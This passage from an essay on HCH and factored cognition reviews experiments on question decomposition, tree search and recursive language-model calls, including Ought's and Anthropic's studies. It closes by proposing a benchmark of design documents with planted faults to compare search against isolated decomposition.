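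SSDP, the other method, saves tokens by merging similar-looking steps and permanently discarding the unexplored branches of the step it removes. It used about 2,000 tokens per problem, regardless of how many were available, because it ran out of branches. On GSM8K, it answered 56.56% of questions correctly with the larger model but only 23.73% with the smaller one. Mahila and colleagues explain that smaller models tend to represent different ideas more similarly, so SSDP merges paths it should keep separate.

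Neither problem has a counterpart in HCH. Hugh doesn't need a minimum number of attempts to estimate a branch's value, and he has no reason to discard a subquestion because it resembles another.

With the original illustrative numbers, finding that search never helped would lower the probability that decomposition works from 0.40 to 0.31. This change is larger than the rise to 0.41 because we expected search to help either way. But published failures involve a particular method in a particular setting, and they are common whether or not decomposition works. If such a failure has a probability of 0.50 when decomposition works and 0.52 when it doesn't, it lowers 0.40 only to 0.39.

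Even a failed attempt at HCH itself could be hard to interpret. In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Wei Dai wrote that when a safety approach makes little progress, there is no good way to tell whether the problem is too hard, the approach is wrong, the researchers aren't good enough, or they started too early. He expected optimists to stay optimistic until it was too late.

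Tree search failures count against HCH only when they are failures of judgement, so the search's tendency to get stuck doesn't count against it. DeepSeek's team found it hard to train a model to assess partial reasoning, and Hugh would face the same difficulty if he relied on such a model to decide which replies to trust. That difficulty is slight evidence against HCH, just as a good evaluator is slight evidence for it.

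## Experiments that test question decomposition itself

Tree search doesn't test most of HCH's requirements, so better evidence has to come from experiments in which people or models split questions and answer the pieces separately. The oldest are from 2018, and those from before 2025 used very small models, human volunteers or language models that are now obsolete, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. But several of their difficulties recurred in 2025 and 2026.

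### Learning from a decomposition that somebody else supplies

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to answer questions without being given the right answers. In one of their five tasks, every string of six 0s and 1s has a value of −1, 0 or 1. A question might ask for the total value of the 16 strings that match 0xx1xx, where each x can be either digit. A hand-written program, standing in for the person, replaces the first x with 0 and then with 1, asks the model for the two smaller totals, and adds them. When no x is left, the program looks up the value.

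The model began with random answers and learned to answer larger questions, one additional split at a time. It learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model that was given correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question.

The largest reduction was in what an expert would have to provide. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. With amplification, the researchers called the decomposing program only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the task, because a second model learned to imitate the program and split the remaining questions.

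This is evidence that a model can learn combined answers directly, and that training can stay stable without an external objective. It partly addresses Charlie Steiner's worry about grounding. However, every tree rested on true facts because the program's lookups were always correct, and a person estimating a transit system's maintenance costs has no equally reliable table to consult.

The answering model also saw all the facts every time, though not the question its subquestion came from. Only the decomposer worked without seeing them all. The experiments therefore didn't test whether a copy can manage with a small part of the material. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments also didn't test whether people can split real questions. Buck Shlegeris, one of the paper's three authors, also had the original idea for an experiment that put people in this position.

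### People who see only part of the problem

*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment run between September and November 2018. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked in ten-minute turns on 40 puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. They solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, but the time was spread unevenly, and 15 puzzles had five or fewer players.

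Some attempts came close, and on one puzzle the players' answer was off by only 0.00000001. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody found. Each player had ten minutes, which was too short to understand the puzzle and the program well enough to find the mistake.

Goldhaber later said there wasn't much to conclude about factored cognition, because he couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software were to blame. The relay was also quite unlike HCH, since players worked one after another on the same code and each could read the puzzle and everybody's notes.

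Ought's later work isolated people more strictly. Ought (2020) had an expert read a whole Roger Ebert film review and make a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built a tree of subclaims and short quotes to support it, and a second expert added quotes against each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and rated how likely it was to hold. Ought counted the claim as true only if every step passed.

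Judges who saw the claim alone did no better than chance. When they also saw quotes, the method classified 65% of claims correctly, and adding a layer of subclaims raised this to 69%. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the pass mark and the way of pooling judgements after seeing the data. Fitting them in the same way gave 55% for the claim alone, even though the judges had no evidence to use. Under two other settings, the deepest trees scored 59% and 55%, while calling every claim false would have scored 51%.

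One of the errors shows how isolation can lead to a wrong answer. The false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and mentioned elsewhere that one was a college graduate. Such clues were scattered through the review, so the second expert couldn't fit them into a short quote. Someone who had read the review would probably not have made this mistake.

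Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases, but the experiment stopped at two layers. It also tested only whether judges could assess the pieces, because people who had read the whole review had already done the splitting. Ought's next published experiments replaced the judges with language models.

### What isolation costs a language model

The cleanest measurement of the price of isolation comes from Anthropic. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, gave a model related to Claude 1.3 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. They compared three ways of working:

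- **Chain of thought:** The model reasons in one call and then answers.
- **Subquestions in one context:** The model writes and answers subquestions in one call, with the original question in view.
- **Subquestions in separate contexts:** One call writes the subquestions. A fresh call answers each of them and sees nothing else. The model can revise the remaining subquestions after reading the replies, and a last call answers the original question with all the replies in front of it.

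In the band example, one fresh call is asked only when The Shins formed, and another is asked the same about Paramore. The table gives averages over four sets of 300 questions.

| Measure | Chain of thought | One context | Separate contexts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after the researchers inserted a mistake into the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
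| Score for how much the answer depended on the full reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer, in percentage points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The two subquestion methods use the same format, so the gap between 85.6% and 81.8% is a reasonable estimate of how much isolation lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell on all four sets of questions. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense without its context, got no useful reply and asked it again unchanged. Even with isolation, the model did slightly better than the 79.7% it scored when it saw worked examples but answered without reasoning.

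In exchange, the written reasoning became a better guide to how the model reached its answer. A call that asks only when The Shins formed doesn't include the user's hint about which answer is right, so the hint can't influence the date. For someone who can't check the final answer and can only inspect the work on the parts, that may be worth losing four points of accuracy. The subquestion format wasn't enough by itself, because with everything in one context the model followed wrong suggestions more often than with an ordinary chain of thought.

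The questions were easy enough that the model got 72.8% right with no examples or reasoning, which left little for decomposition to add. The methods also made different numbers of model calls. Every method included a small search, because the model generated five samples at a time and kept the one that a scoring model preferred.

How much isolation hurts performance may depend on training. Anthropic's model had only 14 worked examples in its prompt. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that learn to work through isolated calls. It tests whether isolation changes what a model learns, apart from the advantage of shorter contexts, and reports that isolation helps with problems outside the training domain.

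### Delegating pieces of a long text

Newer experiments let the model decide what to delegate. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) places a long prompt in a programming environment instead of sending it to the model. The top-level call receives only a short description of the prompt, including its length and opening words. It writes code to look at parts of the prompt, send pieces to fresh calls and combine the replies. Each fresh call receives whatever question and extract the code passes to it.

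This is close to the situation of a person in HCH who has to answer a question about a document too long to read. The main difference is that in the GPT-5 tests, the smaller GPT-5-mini handles the pieces instead of identical copies of GPT-5.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the environment without any fresh calls, which shows what delegation adds. With two levels of calls, a fresh call can delegate again. The pairs task has its own accuracy score from 0 to 100, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers.

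| System | Questions about code | Research across 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting | Finding pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with the environment, no fresh calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of fresh calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder with the environment, no fresh calls | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
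| One level of fresh calls | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

On the research task, GPT-5 alone scored zero because the documents didn't fit in its context, and nearly all of the improvement came from the environment. Delegation made a large difference on the counting task, where the answer depends on almost every line of the text. A fresh call can read a line and classify the question it contains, but without such calls the program had to guess from keywords.

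So GPT-5 could work well with isolated pieces when the material divided naturally into many similar ones. But splitting a list into lines is much easier than identifying the parts of an economic policy. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with coding agents, retrieval and repeated summarising, but not with tree search, so their results don't show whether their method or tree search makes better use of a given number of calls.

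### Who finds the split

HCH also requires Hugh to find good subquestions himself, but in many successful experiments somebody else has found them for the model. In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a human developer did this. The Ought team wanted language models to answer questions about scientific papers, and started with simple programs made up of model calls. To identify the placebo in a medical trial, for instance, one call might find the relevant section and another might read it. When the program failed, the developer looked for the call at fault and improved it, perhaps by first listing every experiment in the paper and then asking about each one.

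On papers set aside for testing, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing placebos, from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants had followed the treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about language-processing research. These gains are large, but the developer had the correct answers throughout, so refining the decompositions was itself a search over ways to split a task, with a reliable evaluator. Hugh would have to choose how to split a task without knowing the correct answers. Reppert and colleagues also improved prompts and added chains of thought, and they say their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model use long texts more effectively.

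They expected models trained on final outcomes to eventually beat such programs unless developers got better tools for building the programs. DeepSeek-R1 was trained this way. Researchers now tend to train models to delegate rather than write the division of labour by hand.

Zhang and colleagues' most informative result for HCH comes from a benchmark of long reasoning problems with interdependent parts. They ran GPT-5.2 on its own, then with the environment and fresh calls, and then with added hints on how to decompose the problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

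| System | All | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| With environment and fresh calls | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| With hints as well | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

In mathematics, GPT-5.2's score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% when it could delegate, and rose to 32.0% when it was also given the hints. The model and its tools were the same with and without the hints, so finding how to split the problem was a large part of the difficulty. The gains in logic and chess are harder to interpret because the model could also run code, and no version of the test let it run code without making fresh calls.

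*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) found the same weakness when it let untrained models delegate parts of long documents to sub-agents. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and a Qwen model delegated only sporadically. Sometimes they tried to read a whole document even though the instructions gave a limit too small for it, and sometimes they handed a sub-agent the exact original question, which Richard Kennaway worried would happen in HCH. Claude Opus 4.6 divided documents sensibly, but it built such large trees that 100 questions cost $300, and it still overcounted.

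*Trained Agentic Context Management* concludes that ordinary training doesn't teach decomposition strategies, at least for a system like this one, and that developers have to teach them. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on only 1,000 examples of a larger model at work, and it improved by a median of 28.3% on four tasks unrelated to the examples.

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes a system closer to HCH because one model fills every position in the tree. The model learns through reinforcement learning when to delegate, how to word a subtask and how to combine the replies. But most subtasks in the experiments were smaller versions of the task above them, and each model trained in a single domain. A question about a security plan would need many kinds of subquestions.

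### Deeper trees and unchecked pieces

A decomposition tree must stay accurate over many levels to reach far beyond one model call. An early GPT-3 experiment on EleutherAI's blog tested this with nested arithmetic. When the model worked in steps, it solved 66.35% of expressions with one level of nesting, 39.45% with two and 17.20% with three. When it answered directly, it solved 15.40%, 4.40% and 1.60%. Working in steps was therefore about four times as accurate as answering directly at one level and nearly eleven times as accurate at three, though by then the answers were too unreliable to use.

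Current models make far fewer arithmetic mistakes, but deeper recursion can still lower their scores. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding levels raised GPT-5's score on pairs from 58.0 to 76.0, but Qwen3-Coder's score on questions about code fell from 56.0% to 44.0% over the same range of depths. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code that failed to run, and so did its fresh calls when they had to write code too. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted output and runaway costs.

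A parent could limit the damage by rejecting bad replies, but *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points out that a subtask the model has invented has no reference answer to check them against. Its method makes the parent write weighted success criteria before the child starts work, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. When Hugh asks for a forecast of passenger numbers, he could likewise specify in advance that it must include a source for current usage and a range of uncertainty.

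During training, however, the method rewards delegation only in trees that solve the whole task, which requires a way to check whether they did. The questions that motivate HCH lack such a check.

### An experiment that would separate the two methods

These experiments compare decomposition with a single call, a single chain, or a different way of handling long texts. A better test for HCH would use the same model, questions and number of calls for search and decomposition, and withhold every answer key until the end.

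Suppose researchers collect hundred-page design documents and plant one serious fault in each. In half of them, the fault is visible on a single page. In the other half, it appears only when somebody combines two distant passages, such as a backup system on page 12 that depends on a generator which, according to page 70, doesn't serve the server room. The model has to find the most serious fault, using 60 calls in one of three ways:

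- **Search:** Every call sees the question and the whole document. Calls propose alternative next steps in an analysis or score unfinished analyses, and the program returns the finished one with the highest score.
- **Isolated decomposition:** The call at the top sees the question and a table of contents. It writes subquestions, and each answering call sees one subquestion and the few pages that its parent chose.
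- **Decomposition with full context:** Answering calls receive the same subquestions as in the isolated version, but they also see the original question and the whole document.

The full-context version should reuse the same subquestions, because if the model wrote new ones, a better score could come from better questions rather than from the extra context. The researchers should also test one long chain of thought and a vote among independent attempts, since either might match the more elaborate methods.

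No model call, program or developer may use the list of planted faults before the final scoring. Search would then have to rely on the model's own judgement, as it would with a real plan. Developers would have to finalise their prompts using other documents, without the kind of feedback that Reppert and colleagues had. Ideally, a specialist could confirm the faults, but neither the model nor an ordinary reader would notice them unaided.

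| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Isolated decomposition beats search and does as well as the full-context version | Factored cognition, because the pieces are useful without the whole |
| Only the full-context version beats search | Splitting questions, but not weak HCH. Strong HCH might still work, because its copies can share documents |
| Isolated decomposition beats the full-context version | Isolation as a benefit in itself, perhaps because it removes distractions |
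| Search beats both kinds of decomposition | The view that comparing several attempts at the whole problem is a better use of extra calls |
| Nothing beats one long chain of thought | Neither method, at least for this model and these questions |

If isolated calls find faults on single pages but miss those that connect distant passages, splitting the question is losing information that the answer needs. The researchers could then repeat the isolated version with subquestions written by an engineer who has read the document but doesn't know the fault. A large improvement would mean that useful subquestions exist but the model can't find them, as the hints to GPT-5.2 suggest for mathematics.

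Calls can differ widely in how many tokens they read. If a page has 500 tokens, a call that reads the whole document reads 50,000 tokens, while a call that reads four pages reads 2,000. The isolated version could make 25 times as many calls for the same amount of reading. A second comparison should therefore fix the number of tokens instead of the number of calls, because part of the case for decomposition is that narrow calls use less compute.

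The test would also have to be larger than most of those above. If the true success rates were 50% and 65%, about 170 documents per method would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a gap as small as the 3.8-point drop from isolation in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' study would take about 1,500 documents per method. Using the same documents for every method should reduce both numbers.
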